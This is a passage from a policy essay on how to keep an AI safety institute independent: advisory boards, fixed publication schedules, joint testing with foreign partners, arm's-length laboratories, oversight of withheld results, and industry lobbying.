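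Advisers from across the political spectrum could help an institute answer accusations of partisanship, especially if at least one of them thought the risks were exaggerated and could attach a dissent to a report. But a balanced board did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, and balance does little to answer the claim that another agency can do the same job.

A fixed publication schedule takes little effort and would have been useful in June. The American institute had no regular series on American models, so the public learned of the pause from a newspaper. A schedule can't make a minister publish, but if the institute had promised results every quarter, readers would have noticed a missing report themselves.

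A partner abroad offers more protection, because two institutes could test a model together and agree beforehand that either may publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the American institute share information with friendly counterparts, though sharing a developer's secrets would still require the developer's consent. The American and British institutes published a joint report on a Chinese model during the pause. The arrangement is weaker for American models, because the White House can interrupt British access to them. The EU AI Office would be harder to shut out, since it can demand access by law, but it also has to protect trade secrets.

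### What protection costs

Politicians can stop listening to an institute that keeps its distance from them. The Federation of American Scientists' arm's-length laboratory would keep scientists away from daily politics. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would instead make the institute's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a direct line to the National Security Council. That version would cost $67–155 million a year and employ 80–150 technical staff.

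British experience favours keeping an institute close to political leaders, but a director who briefs the president every week has a lot to lose by publishing something the president dislikes. It seems better for officials inside government to give advice while scientists at an outside laboratory run the tests and publish the results under a contract that officials can't change report by report. The advisers could then lose their influence after an election without the laboratory losing its data.

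An institute sometimes has good reason to keep results secret. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, the institute should wait until the flaw is repaired before reporting it, and can then publish a summary that omits the method. Permanent secrecy may be justified for some biological results. But the institute should still disclose whether a test took place. Officials will always be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous, so someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee with security clearance, must be able to see what they withheld.

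Experts whom nobody can remove may also be wrong. It would be alarming if no minister could have dismissed a British director who treated the accident of July 2026 as unimportant. The Federation's plan for a larger institute includes a Government Accountability Office review after three years and a separate National Academies study of the institute's science. Both would judge the institute's record as a whole, which is safer than letting a minister judge each finding. The reviewers need protection too, because a House committee has tried to halve the Accountability Office's budget.

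Giving an AI safety institute more power would bring it more opponents. The committee vote of 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act was for a body with no regulatory authority. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* counts voluntary testing among the "building blocks" of a safety framework, but companies might be less supportive of an institute that could delay a product worth billions. Leading the Future, which spent heavily against Alex Bores over a state law, would presumably spend more to influence who runs a national licensing office.

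Still, weakness didn't protect the American institute, and the EU AI Office has kept its main powers despite heavier lobbying. A right to test models and publish summaries, without the power to block models, would probably provoke less opposition than a licensing requirement while still protecting the work that outsiders most need.
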